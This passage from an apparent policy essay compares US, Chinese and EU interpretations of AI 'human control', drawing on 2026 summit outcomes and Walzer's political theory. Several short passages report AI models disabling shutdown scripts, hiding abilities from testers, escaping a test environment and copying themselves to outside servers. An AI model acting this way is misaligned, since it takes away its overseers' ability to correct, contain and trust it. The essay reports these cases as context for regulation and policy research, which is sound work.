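|---|---|---|
| Talks (September) | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November | A "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November |
| Incidents (September) | A communication channel for "SI incidents" | A communication channel for "AI incidents" |
| Name of the technology (September) | Both sides agreed to call it "super intelligence" | No such agreement on the official list of outcomes |
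| Limits on AI (November) | Trump: he and Xi agreed that guardrails were good | Xi: the two countries should keep AI under human control |
| Military decisions (November) | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent: the leaders agreed that humans should always be involved | Nothing in the official readout |

#### Washington, September

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) both record the September outcomes. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews, quotes their passages on AI together. Apart from the name of the technology, the passages match almost word for word, which suggests that officials negotiated the sentences. The dialogue and the incident channel are therefore the best-supported agreements of the year.

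Both are agreements to communicate. Before the summit, according to Roytburg, Bessent said that the United States had proposed a mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. But Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither government has made clear which incidents would qualify or what it would tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

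"Super intelligence" is Trump's name for AI in general, though researchers usually reserve the word for systems that far surpass people at almost everything. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that the two leaders agreed on the term. The Chinese list, which includes the arrival of two giant pandas at Zoo Atlanta, does not mention the new name and uses "AI" throughout. The American and Chinese sentences cover the same incidents if officials use the term in Trump's sense, but the American sentence would cover far fewer if they later adopted the researchers' sense.

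Human control is not among the eight outcomes on the Chinese list either. Xi raised it in his remarks at the White House. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes him as saying that the two countries had the capability and responsibility to ensure that AI development "is always under human control and serves the well-being of the people". Roytburg notes that this closely echoed what speakers had told the Security Council the day before. The phrase was therefore already in wide use, and its recurrence is only modest evidence that governments arrived at it separately.

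Trump had posted that morning that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", adding: "That is China's position also. Our guardrail is the DOJ [Department of Justice]!" Two days earlier, he had told the UN General Assembly that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control AI. His private remarks sound different in China's readout, which *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) quotes: "AI concerns the future of humanity." The White House had published no readout of its own by the next morning.

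Each side therefore described the other as holding a view close to its own. Trump presented Xi as content to leave AI alone, and the Chinese foreign ministry presented Trump as worried about humanity's future. Both may have reported the conversation honestly but selectively. Without a matching American account, the sentence about humanity's future is a Chinese report of what Trump said, not a joint statement.

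The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) describes the leaders' comments that day as the first time they had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity. But neither leader mentioned such a threat in the public remarks the article quotes, so the description is true only in the sense that both spoke about AI while such warnings were in the news.

A similar difficulty arises over misuse. In the Chinese readout, Xi told Trump that the two sides "can" jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. Soon afterwards, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that the two presidents had agreed to do so. Chinese officials had thus gone from describing a proposal to describing an agreement, but China's list of outcomes doesn't include it. They also valued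 the talks for reasons other than safety, and The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports their positive view of the dialogue.

#### Shenzhen, November

The two presidents met again on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese readout, Xi says the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The readout attributes remarks to Trump about bilateral relations and Taiwan but none about AI. It does not mention the dialogue or the incident channel.

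Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had agreed that AI guardrails were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Catherine Thorbecke's column *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) quotes his phrase "joint guardrails" and notes that he gave no details. "Guardrails" could mean very little, since in September he had applied the word to his own Justice Department. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he also warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation. He may see no conflict between guardrails arranged between two powers and his opposition to worldwide rules.

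The most concrete claim came a day later from Bessent, in an interview with the American broadcaster CNBC. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three descriptions of the agreement, which are not equivalent:

- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
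- No "major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

The first version would cover a drone choosing whether to fire at a single truck. The second would probably not cover that drone but would restrict AI throughout a large attack. The third concerns only the launch, so a commander could approve an operation and then let machines choose its targets. "Involved" is also weaker than "in control", because someone who watches a screen and can object is involved even if the system acts by default. The third version would still help prevent accidental war if both armed forces kept to it, because it would stop a machine from starting a major attack alone.

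Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI…* (2026) notes that no written statement after the talks mentioned the agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how it would work. Bessent's report is plausible despite China's silence, because China's ambassador to the UN had said in September that humans should always keep the final decision. But anyone who later accused China of breaking the agreement could cite only an American official's words.

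The three largest nuclear powers did issue a written text in Shenzhen on the same day. In the declaration (Xinhua, *Full text*, 2026), Xi, Trump and President Putin of Russia "reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but did not mention AI or repeat the 2024 commitment to human control over nuclear decisions. According to the Korea Times, Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put the military agreement in writing.

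### Which words recur

Human control appears more often than any other safeguard, but governments apply it to different things. At Bletchley, they worried about AI systems that might not follow human intentions. The Lima commitment covered only one decision about nuclear weapons. Xi now applies human control to all AI, while Bessent speaks of human involvement in military decisions. A government could satisfy some of these and not others, for example by forbidding machines to launch missiles while its laboratories trained a model that nobody could reliably shut down.

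Misuse is also a recurring theme in joint statements, although the United States and China have jointly named it as a danger only in broad terms. Both have also repeatedly accepted that some AI risks cross borders and that governments should discuss them. This is the easiest point to accept, because a government can hold talks without changing what its laboratories or armed forces do.

The two governments have agreed much less explicitly on human survival. Neither the Bletchley Declaration nor the statements that the United States and China have both confirmed since then promise to prevent human extinction. The closest language is the Bletchley Declaration's reference to catastrophic harm. A government that thinks catastrophic harm from AI should be prevented can hardly make an exception for the death of everyone, so the survival norm can be inferred from what both governments signed. However,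 the signatories described a danger without stating a prohibition.

Some analysts told ABC News that out-of-control AI is in theory a threat to both powers, and that an extinction event would devastate both China and the United States. That gives both governments an interest in preventing it, but having an interest is different from acknowledging a duty. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said both have also "professed the value of AI for global competition", which makes strong joint action difficult. In the Shenzhen declaration, the same leaders said plainly that nuclear war "must never be fought", but they have not yet jointly said anything so direct about AI.

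## How democratic and authoritarian governments interpret the same words

Chinese, European and Russian officials have all said something close to "AI must stay under human control so that it does not cause a catastrophe", though no government has issued that exact sentence. The sentence doesn't specify what counts as a catastrophe, which humans should have control, who judges the danger, what governments and companies must do, or what they may sacrifice. A government that answers these questions based on its own values and institutions is giving the sentence a thick reading.

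Domestic laws and strategies are better evidence of how a government interprets a shared norm than diplomatic statements are, because officials write them for companies and agencies that have to act on them. But some of these texts are advice rather than binding rules.

In China, the Interim Measures for Generative AI Services (2023) are binding. Two of their requirements, described in *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), are adherence to "core socialist values" and security assessments for services that can influence public opinion. China's AI Safety Governance Framework covers a wider range of dangers but is not binding. TC260, a standards committee, writes it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. TC260 has issued three yearly versions, from *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) to *AI Safety Governance Framework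 3.0* (2026). 陈 (2026) reports in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* that Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar, told state television that regulators can still use the framework as a yardstick for companies.

The European Union's AI Act (2024) is binding law. A voluntary *Code of Practice* (2025) gives companies one way to comply with its rules for general-purpose models. The code's safety chapter applies only to the most advanced of these models, according to the website artificialintelligenceact.eu. Current American federal policy rests largely on Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026 and which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

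The table gives each government's answers. Entries in italics are inferences from the texts.

| Question | China | European Union | United States (federal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a catastrophe? | Harms up to a threat to human survival | Large-scale harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society | Threats to national security, mostly cyberattacks |
| Whose control? | The user's, *within limits that the party sets* | That of the people who oversee a particular system | *The developer's, by default* |
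| Who judges the danger? | The CAC and other state bodies | The developer first, then the EU's AI Office | The director of the National Security Agency, for cyber capabilities |
| What must be done? | Register services, assess their security and label AI content | Test the most capable models, reduce their risks and report serious incidents | Agencies must improve their cyber defences, but developers have no new duties |
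| What may be sacrificed? | *Free expression, but as little growth as possible* | *Some money and speed* | Up to 30 days before release, if the developer agrees |

### Catastrophe and the word *anquan*

The AI Act regulates "systemic risk", meaning the risk that the most capable models will do large-scale harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, but it does not define catastrophe. Its preamble mentions chain reactions that could affect an entire city, a disaster far smaller than human extinction. California's Senate Bill 53 is more exact, treating a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than a billion dollars of damage.

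Chinese texts refer more openly to the largest dangers. In 2025 TC260 warned that AI might one day acquire outside resources, copy itself and seek power, with a risk of "vying with humanity for control" (translation quoted in Jiang, 2025, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*). In 2026 it called for prompt action against risks to people's lawful rights, the public interest, national security, and human survival and development. It also called for research into agreed rules on AI's catastrophic risks.

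Trump's order is mainly about hacking. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order treats AI as "both a strategic asset and an emerging attack vector". It contains nothing about loss of control, although the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended research on controlling AI systems. The order therefore covers only the government concerns that Trump chose to act on in June 2026.

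A Chinese reader would find it harder to separate these subjects, because one word, *anquan* (安全), means both safety (protection from accidents) and security (protection from enemies). On the cover of the 2026 framework, *anquan* appears both in the title, translated as "AI Safety Governance Framework", and in the name of the committee that wrote it, translated as "National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity".

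Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 raises the same difficulty. He asked how to guarantee *anquan* when algorithms take part in decisions. The official English text, Xi's *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), uses "security". The translation in the newsletter Sinocism, Xi's *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), uses "safety". English readers might think of spies or of a faulty autopilot, depending on which version they read.

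Chinese security doctrine matters more than the dictionary in interpreting *anquan* (safety or security). Since 2014 Xi has promoted an "overall national security outlook" that treats political security as the basis of every other kind. The 2015 National Security Law begins its definition of national security with the state's political power, before sovereignty and the people's welfare. The doctrine was not written for AI, but TC260 lists national security among the things that AI can endanger. This suggests that officials may treat a chatbot that turns people against the party as an *anquan* problem even if it injures nobody.

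TC260 also applies *anquan* to trade. It lists foreign export controls among AI's "inherent" risks because they could cut off the supply of chips and software. Model hallucinations appear in the same part of the framework. The American government regards its chip controls as a security measure. Chinese and American delegations could therefore agree to reduce "AI safety risks" without agreeing on whether those risks include American export controls.

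But a government can use one word for both safety and security without adopting this reading. German *Sicherheit* also covers both, and Germany applies the same AI Act as English-speaking Ireland. English has separate words for the two ideas, yet in 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the American counterpart dropped "safety" from its name.

### Whose control

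In 2025 TC260 wrote that humans should "retain the final decision-making authority" at critical stages of AI systems, and suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations (Sheehan and Singer, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, 2025). In May 2026 Chinese regulators issued guidelines on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The guidelines give users the final say over an agent's decisions (The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, 2026).

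These passages do not mention the Communist Party. Sheehan and Singer infer its role when they write of the party's fear that AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control". The inference is reasonable, because the state also limits what a user may do with an AI system that obeys perfectly. Suppose someone in Shanghai tells an agent to circulate a banned petition, and it does. The user has kept control of the agent, but a Chinese regulator would hardly count this as successful human control.

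The AI Act gives control to the individuals who oversee high-risk systems. Providers must design these systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that overseers can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. For some uses of facial recognition, two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. These duties do not apply yet. Mills (2026) reports in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them until at least December 2027. But the Act's rules for general-purpose models already apply, and under the code of practice they cover loss of control.

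Trump's order does not assign control to anyone, so in practice control stays with developers and their customers. His remark that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president suggests a more personal idea of control, which fits awkwardly with democratic government because the guardrail would change whenever voters chose someone else.

The AI Act also exempts systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, so "human control" in European law is a civilian requirement. A European army could automate its missile defences without breaking the Act's rules, even though accidental war is one of the main routes to catastrophe.

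### Who judges the danger

In the United States, the director of the National Security Agency, an intelligence service, decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of how well they can attack computer systems. A model that was bad at hacking but good at evading its developer might therefore never qualify. Developers can also decline to take part in the scheme.

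Under the EU's code, the developer makes the first judgement about its own model. It sets its own levels of acceptable risk, tests the model against them and explains the results to the AI Office. The office can demand more information or test the model itself, and an official can overrule the developer.

Chinese agencies make more of the first judgements themselves. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cybersecurity 2026* that providers of generative AI must file their algorithms with the central CAC and their services with its provincial offices. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the authorities have also started building a safety benchmark for large models. The problems Chen mentions are data leaks and hallucinations, which are real faults but fall far short of an AI system competing with humanity for control.

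Outsiders play some part in all three systems. The Straits Times notes that Chinese standards let developers commission outside assessments and envisage independent researchers testing open models, but that China, unlike Anthropic, has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies. Secrecy is not unique to authoritarian states, since the NSA's tests are classified. The clearer difference is that Americans and Europeans who think officials have passed a dangerous model can campaign to replace the government, while Chinese citizens cannot.

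Governments may also look harder for danger abroad than at home. In September 2026 China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure. A month earlier, a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, had got out of a test environment run by Britain's AI Security Institute. Both dangers may be real. But if a shared rule left each government to judge the danger for itself, each could overlook its own companies' mistakes.

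### What must be done and what may be sacrificed

Suppose a company discovers that one of its models has copied itself to an outside server. Nobody is hurt, and engineers delete the copy the next day. Under the EU's code, the company should report the incident to the AI Office within five days. China's May 2026 guidelines require developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from such behaviour in agents. Trump's order requires nothing of the company. It directs prosecutors to pursue people who use AI to break into computers, but no person did so here.

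*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) finds that catastrophic risk has entered Chinese policy through non-binding documents, while the binding rules emphasise content. It cites an Asia Society analysis that puts control of information first in the government's implicit ranking of risks. Mills reports that in April 2026 the CAC told local authorities to take action against Jianying, Jimeng AI and other popular apps for failing to label AI-generated content.

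Sheehan and Singer compare the framework to voluntary American guidance on managing AI risk, but expect China to turn its version into binding standards much faster. Rules on labelling AI content went from guidance to binding standards within a year. The amended Cybersecurity Law has also included a provision on AI since January 2026, and Mills puts its maximum fine for serious violations at 10 million yuan, or about $1.5 million.

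All three governments are reluctant to give up growth. TC260 calls innovation the "first priority" of AI governance and, in the same sentence, calls for equal attention to development and *anquan*. Sheehan and Singer judge that China gives more weight to development in practice. The EU delayed its rules on high-risk systems after pressure from industry, though Mills notes that it did not weaken the obligations. Under Trump's order, the government asks developers for no more than 30 days' access to a covered model before they share it with other trusted partners. The order also states that nothing in that part authorises compulsory licensing. Companies had argued that a longer review would slow their releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

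China and the EU differ more over freedom of expression. The requirement to uphold core socialist values restricts what Chinese users can read and write with AI, which suggests that officials see this restriction as a purpose of control rather than a drawback. The AI Act lists fundamental rights among what systemic risk threatens, so a regulator who suppressed free speech to keep AI safe would cause one of the harms the Act is meant to prevent. TC260 also aims to protect people's rights, but it specifies *lawful* rights, and in China the party decides what the law allows.

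### Japan, Russia and Singapore

Japan is a democracy, but its AI Promotion Act (2025) differs from both European law and Trump's order. It sets up a national AI strategy under the prime minister and tells companies to cooperate with it. The government can investigate cases in which AI has violated people's rights and advise the companies involved, but the Act contains no fines. The government wants Japan to be the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI, so it asks companies to act responsibly without making them prove that they have done so.

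President Putin approved Russia's national AI strategy in 2019 and revised it in 2024. Its principles include human rights, a ban on using AI to harm people deliberately, and the prevention of unintended harm. They also include technological sovereignty, meaning that Russia should be sufficiently independent in AI. Russia insists at the UN that each state should choose its own controls, which is consistent with that principle.

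Singapore is harder to classify because it holds regular elections, but the same party has won all of them since independence, and scholars disagree about how competitive they are. The *Model AI Governance Framework* from IMDA, a government regulator, calls for "meaningful human control and oversight" of AI agents but says that continuous oversight "becomes impractical at scale". Someone who oversees a thousand agents cannot check each payment or database change before it happens. The same problem arises where China's guidelines give users the final say, because a user may approve decisions faster than anyone could understand them.

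### What regime type explains

Democracies disagree about what companies must do, so regime type does not determine how governments read the sentence on this point. European law imposes duties on the developers of the most capable models, Japan's law encourages cooperation without penalties, and Trump's order lets developers choose whether to participate. China is closer to the EU than to the United States because it has binding rules on filing and labelling, though European and Chinese regulators require different things of companies.

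Authoritarian leaders are not always less willing than democratic ones to talk about danger. In Shanghai Xi called for early warning and emergency response systems and for constant refinement of measures "to forestall loss of control". Trump spent much of the same year arguing against new curbs. Talking about danger is easier than regulating it, and Xi's speech also promised international training programmes and praised China's AI industry. Still, the contrast is hard to reconcile with the idea that only democracies take AI catastrophe seriously.

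European and Chinese texts describe loss of control in similar terms, and both cover models that copy themselves, deceive people or resist shutdown. TC260's 2026 framework contains a box on models that disabled their own shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from testers and broke out of tests into real systems. It attributes these cases to industry reports, so the most likely explanation for the similarity is that European and Chinese drafters read much of the same research and news. Bengio and colleagues list the EU's code and the 2025 Chinese framework together as new guidance on managing risk. A shared account of how control could fail gives governments a common starting point, but it doesn't settle who should have control.

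Regime type explains more on that question. Rulers who cannot lose an election can easily treat a threat to their power as a threat to national security. This fits China's doctrine of political security and its limits on what AI may produce. In a democracy, a model that helps people vote out the government has not escaped human control in any legal sense.

Democracies also regulate what models produce. The EU's code treats large-scale manipulation as a systemic risk, and in July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only ideologically neutral language models. But his order covers government purchases, while China's measures cover services for the general public. Neither European nor American rules give the ruling party's doctrine a special place in law.

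Even here the evidence is limited. China's content rules might reflect the ideology of a ruling party that claims to guide the whole of society more than they reflect authoritarian rule in general. The short list of principles in Russia's strategy is not detailed enough to show which explanation is right.

### The race, legal tradition and the government of the day

A country's position in the AI race would explain some differences that regime type cannot. The leading country loses most if everyone has to slow down, while countries behind it gain from open access to models and chips. Trump's order refers to enhancing American "global AI dominance". Xi asked other countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, as China would want them to if it depended on foreign chips. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* treats the conference as a venue for Beijing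 to pitch an alternative model of AI development amid rising competition with the United States.

This explanation also works for the EU, up to a point. artificialintelligenceact.eu gives three examples of models covered by the code's safety chapter, all from American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google). It is easier to impose costs on an industry that is mostly based elsewhere. But Japan also trails the United States in AI, and it chose a much lighter law. Chinese drafters don't simply defend their own industry either. Chinese companies promote open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, yet TC260 warns that users can remove the safeguards and that developers cannot repair every copy.

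Legal tradition affects the form of the rules more than their strictness. The AI Act builds on the EU's older product safety laws, so it relies on technical documentation and conformity checks. China has regulated particular technologies through administrative rules, which its agencies can issue without a comprehensive law. In the United States, Congress had passed no binding AI law by early 2026, according to *Bounding the Black Box*, so presidents have relied on executive orders.

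But any of these governments can depart from its tradition. The United States has long required official approval for new drugs, aircraft designs and nuclear plants, so it could do the same for AI. Governments can also borrow a legal technique without adopting the political system in which it developed. Vietnam, a one-party state, passed an AI law in December 2025 that sorts systems by risk, much as the EU does.

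Which administration is in power explains the United States' interpretation better than any other single factor. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. His definition of those models included ones that could evade human control through deception. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The constitution, the legal tradition and the country's lead in AI had not changed. AI models had become more capable, but that would have been a reason to keep the reporting requirement.

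Individual advisers may also matter. Trump was due to sign an earlier draft of his order on 21 May 2026 but refused a few hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, calls the version he signed in June "scaled-back". However, Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) describes it as nearly identical to a draft that leaked on 22 May. Sacks may therefore have delayed the order without changing much of it.

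Elections make it normal for a democracy to reverse its policy, so a Chinese negotiator who reached an understanding with Biden had good reason to wonder whether his successor would honor it. An American negotiator would have less reason to expect a sudden change of leader in Beijing, but also fewer ways to find out whether officials there disagreed with Xi.

Xi has led China throughout the period, so it offers no similar test of a change in government, but its position has still changed. TC260 described loss of control as a distant possibility in 2024, made preventing it a governing principle in 2025, and in 2026 added a separate framework for managing the risks of AI agents. Wen attributed the new focus on agents to the technology itself, because models had begun to carry out tasks as well as answer questions, and their actions could now affect the physical world.

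## Whether a government speaks for its society's morality

In Walzer's theory, moralities belong to societies, but governments sign the agreements about AI. When Xi Jinping says that AI must stay under human control, he may be expressing something most Chinese people believe, or only the policy of the party he leads. The same doubt applies to an American president whose AI policy many voters dislike. Unless each government speaks for its society on the subject, an agreement between them is not evidence that the two societies share a norm.

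### The presumption of fit

Walzer considered a similar question when writing about war. His book *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) defended a strict rule against invading other countries, even badly governed ones, and four reviewers complained that it put the rights of states above those of individuals. Walzer (1980), in *The Moral Standing of States*, replied that he wanted to protect the political community underneath the state. Its members owe one another duties built up over generations, and the government is only their instrument, which rulers sometimes turn against them. Even then, he argued, foreigners should presume a "fit" between the community and its government, and treat the state as a people governed according to its own traditions rather than as rulers serving themselves.

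Mueller (2006), in *Michael Walzer on the Moral Legitimacy of States*, finds two arguments for this presumption. The first is that foreigners have no direct experience of another people's loyalties and resentments, so they are poor judges of whether the government represents them. The second, based on self-determination, is that even foreigners who judged correctly would be making a decision that belongs to the people concerned.

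Walzer tests the argument about self-determination with an imaginary case. Algerian revolutionaries promise a secular democracy but end up with a repressive military and religious regime that has deep roots in Algerian culture. Sweden has a chemical that, added to Algeria's water supply, would turn every Algerian into a Swedish-style social democrat with no sense of loss. Nobody would have to fight, and Walzer assumes his readers would much prefer the result. But he is certain that Sweden should not use the chemical, because the Algerians' religion and politics have a value for them that foreigners' preferences cannot override.

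The presumption fails when a government massacres or enslaves its people or expels very large numbers of them, and when a nation within the state is in active revolt. It also applies only to foreigners. Walzer holds that a state can be legitimate abroad and illegitimate at home, where citizens are always free to rebel against an undemocratic government. He says foreign officials must act "as if" a tyrannical state were legitimate, meaning that they must not make war on it, but he does not rule out every kind of diplomatic or economic pressure.

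Walzer's presumption gives a government some reason to negotiate with whoever rules another country and to treat their signature as the state's, though he was not discussing treaties. It does not show that the people agree with what their rulers signed. Walzer allows that the fit between a people and its government may consist of habit, loyalty to a leader or reluctance to change. He also recalls Iran under the Shah, where a revolution came suddenly from previously invisible political currents.

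### Luban, Doppelt and Beitz

David Luban thought Walzer had set the standard for governments too low. As Mueller explains, Luban held that a government's standing, abroad as well as at home, depends on its people's consent. He also gave priority to "socially basic" rights, which people need in order to enjoy any other right. These include security from killing and torture, and access to food, shelter and clean water. Foreigners could use force to protect these rights, provided the expected benefits justified the harm. In *The Romance of the Nation State*, Luban accused Walzer of accepting a nationalist myth that glosses over class conflict, violence and repression.

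The two men disagreed about Nicaragua, where the Sandinista rebels lost a first campaign against the Somoza government in September 1978 and won a second in 1979. Luban thought foreigners should have rescued the rebels from their first defeat. Walzer replied that the rebels used the months between the campaigns to broaden their coalition, and that their new allies made them commit to a particular kind of regime. Foreign troops would have cut that bargaining short. The example supports Walzer's claim that such a process has value, but it does not answer Luban's concern for the people the government killed in the meantime.

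Gerald Doppelt asked why anyone should call the result self-determination if it reflected only the balance of military strength inside the country. Walzer answered that soldiers and police come from families, villages and classes, and will not fight for long for a regime without some social support. His answer assumes that rulers need many people to coerce the rest. A government that could hand much of its policing and surveillance to AI systems would need fewer, so its survival would be weaker evidence of support. This gives outsiders a reason, which Walzer could hardly have considered in 1980, to doubt the fit between such a government and its people.

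Charles Beitz (1979) argued in *Political theory and international relations* that a state's claim to autonomy should depend on how just its domestic institutions are. He also argued that states had become too interdependent to count as separate political arenas. Walzer replied that decisions made inside Cuba, Yugoslavia and Iran had changed life there more than any foreign decision short of an invasion could have done. Walzer was probably right about how countries get their constitutions. But Beitz's point about interdependence has more force for AI, because a dangerous system built in one country could kill people in others who had no part in the decision.

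Beitz (2018) recalls in *Fifty Years of Global Justice* that the dispute helped to divide later writing on global justice into "statist" and "cosmopolitan" camps. Neither side won it outright. In *The Moral Standing of States Revisited*, Beitz (2009) conceded that none of the critics had thought enough about what self-determination means and why it matters. But he also found Walzer's idea of "fit" ambiguous. In one passage Walzer treats it as something outsiders must presume, in another as the standard of legitimacy, and in a third as a fact that can hold even when a state is objectively illegitimate. This ambiguity is a problem for anyone inferring a society's morality from its government's words. Citizens may endorse their government's policy on AI, put up with it or never have heard of it, and in each case there could be a fit "of some sort".

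### Sutch's less conservative Walzer

Sutch (2009), in *International justice and the reform of global governance*, accepts that Walzer's earlier work fits his common reputation as mainly a defender of non-intervention, but argues that Walzer later went well beyond it. Sutch's main evidence is the essay "Governing the Globe", in which Walzer imagines a United Nations with its own military force, a World Court that can make arrests, and trade bodies that enforce labour and environmental standards. Regional federations would share power with states, and parties and unions would organise across borders. Walzer wants many centres of authority because he fears that a single one could become tyrannical.

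Sutch explains the change through reiteration. People used to recognise one another's minimal claims in occasional encounters, but ethnic cleansing, refugee movements and migration have made these encounters almost constant. Sutch thinks that minimal rights to life and liberty have therefore become a lasting part of how people argue about world politics, and that people have learned how badly a system of sovereign states protects those rights.

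Sutch is partly reconstructing Walzer's position. He writes of what Walzer's claim "must be", and he suggests that thin norms are becoming "freestanding", which is hard to reconcile with Walzer's view that they are embedded in thick moralities. But Walzer himself proposed the new institutions, which would let people speak across borders without going through their governments. If Sutch is right, a shared norm against AI catastrophe could appear in what unions, scientists and campaigners say to one another, even where their governments have signed no agreement.

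### A norm narrower than the minimum

Walzer's minimum forbids torture and tyranny as well as murder. The survival norm covers only a small part of this, so a government could do all it can to keep AI from destroying humanity and still torture prisoners and jail its critics. Signing an agreement on AI would not excuse such abuses. In 2022 the UN human rights office found that China's detention of Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim groups in Xinjiang may amount to crimes against humanity, which China denies. Democracies can violate the minimum too, as the United States did when it tortured prisoners after the attacks of September 2001.

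On the other hand, Walzer says that his universalism does not require democratic government "in all times and places". He expects some societies to produce religious republics, liberal oligarchies or military chiefdoms that suit their own histories, but he prohibits brutal repression of either minorities or majorities. Whether an authoritarian government violates the minimum therefore depends on how it treats the people it rules, and Walzer does not say exactly how harsh that treatment must be to count as tyranny.

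A government can also violate the minimum without losing the presumption of fit. Mueller notes that in *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer summarised John Stuart Mill's view that a people has no right to foreign protection "even against a bloody repression". Nardin, in *From Right to Intervene to Duty to Protect*, reports that Walzer sees "a chasm, with nastiness on one side and genocide on the other". So there are many regimes that outsiders may condemn by the minimum but may not invade. Presumably other governments may also make agreements with these regimes.

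In his defence of humanitarian intervention, Nardin rejects the idea that only states with good moral records may stop a massacre. He mentions Vietnam, which did not respect human rights at home but drove the murderous Khmer Rouge from power in Cambodia. By the same reasoning, a repressive government does the right thing when it shuts down a dangerous AI project, and other governments have reason to help it.

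But that help could make the repression worse. Software that tracks who uses powerful AI models, and for what, might help catch someone designing a pathogen, but it might also lead the police to a dissident. If foreign governments supplied it without conditions, they would uphold one part of the minimum while weakening another. A government that brutally represses a minority also cannot plausibly claim to speak for that minority's morality, even if most other citizens support it.

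### How citizens can contest an official reading

If a government's reading of a norm differs from its people's, citizens can argue with the government in terms it has already accepted. In his 1985 Harvard lectures, Walzer contrasted two kinds of social critic. One resembles an imperial judge in a colony, who applies principles from elsewhere. The other, the "connected critic", argues with fellow citizens from principles they already hold, sometimes at great personal risk. Walzer's examples of connected critics include Gandhi in India and George Orwell in Britain. Such critics may pick up ideas abroad but have to tie them to the local culture.

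Walzer thinks such critics will always find a standard to appeal to, because rulers who claim to serve everyone, as the pharaohs did, give them one. Here he draws on Marx and the Italian communist Antonio Gramsci. The middle-class French revolutionaries of 1789 demanded equality, mostly meaning equality before the law and careers open to talent. Later radicals used the same word against the inequalities of capitalism. The novelist Ignazio Silone wrote that people become revolutionaries by taking seriously the principles their teachers taught them.

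Citizens can use official statements about AI in the same way, although Walzer does not discuss them. Neither a Chinese nor an American critic would need a foreign theory to do this. The Chinese critic could agree with Xi that AI should stay under human control, then ask how people can control a technology when censors delete their complaints about it. The American critic could start from the Declaration of Independence's principle that governments derive their powers from the consent of the governed, then ask who consented to let companies decide how much risk everyone else should bear.

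Citizens may also hear the criticism and reject it. Walzer gives the example of workers who think they have enough equality under capitalism. He denies that they suffer from "false consciousness". He accepts that they can be mistaken about facts, such as the size of income differences, but does not see how they could be mistaken about the value of equality in their own lives. This distinction matters for AI because many of the facts are secret. People who accept an official assurance that a model is safe might share all their government's values and still change their minds if they saw the test results. Critics' silence is also not evidence that they agree when they risk prison for speaking.

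### What surveys have asked

Surveys can reach people who would never publish a criticism. Gallup, YouGov and Ipsos have polled the public about AI, and Nick Corvino and a colleague at Peking University surveyed students at China's two leading universities. The table summarizes each question.

| Survey | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
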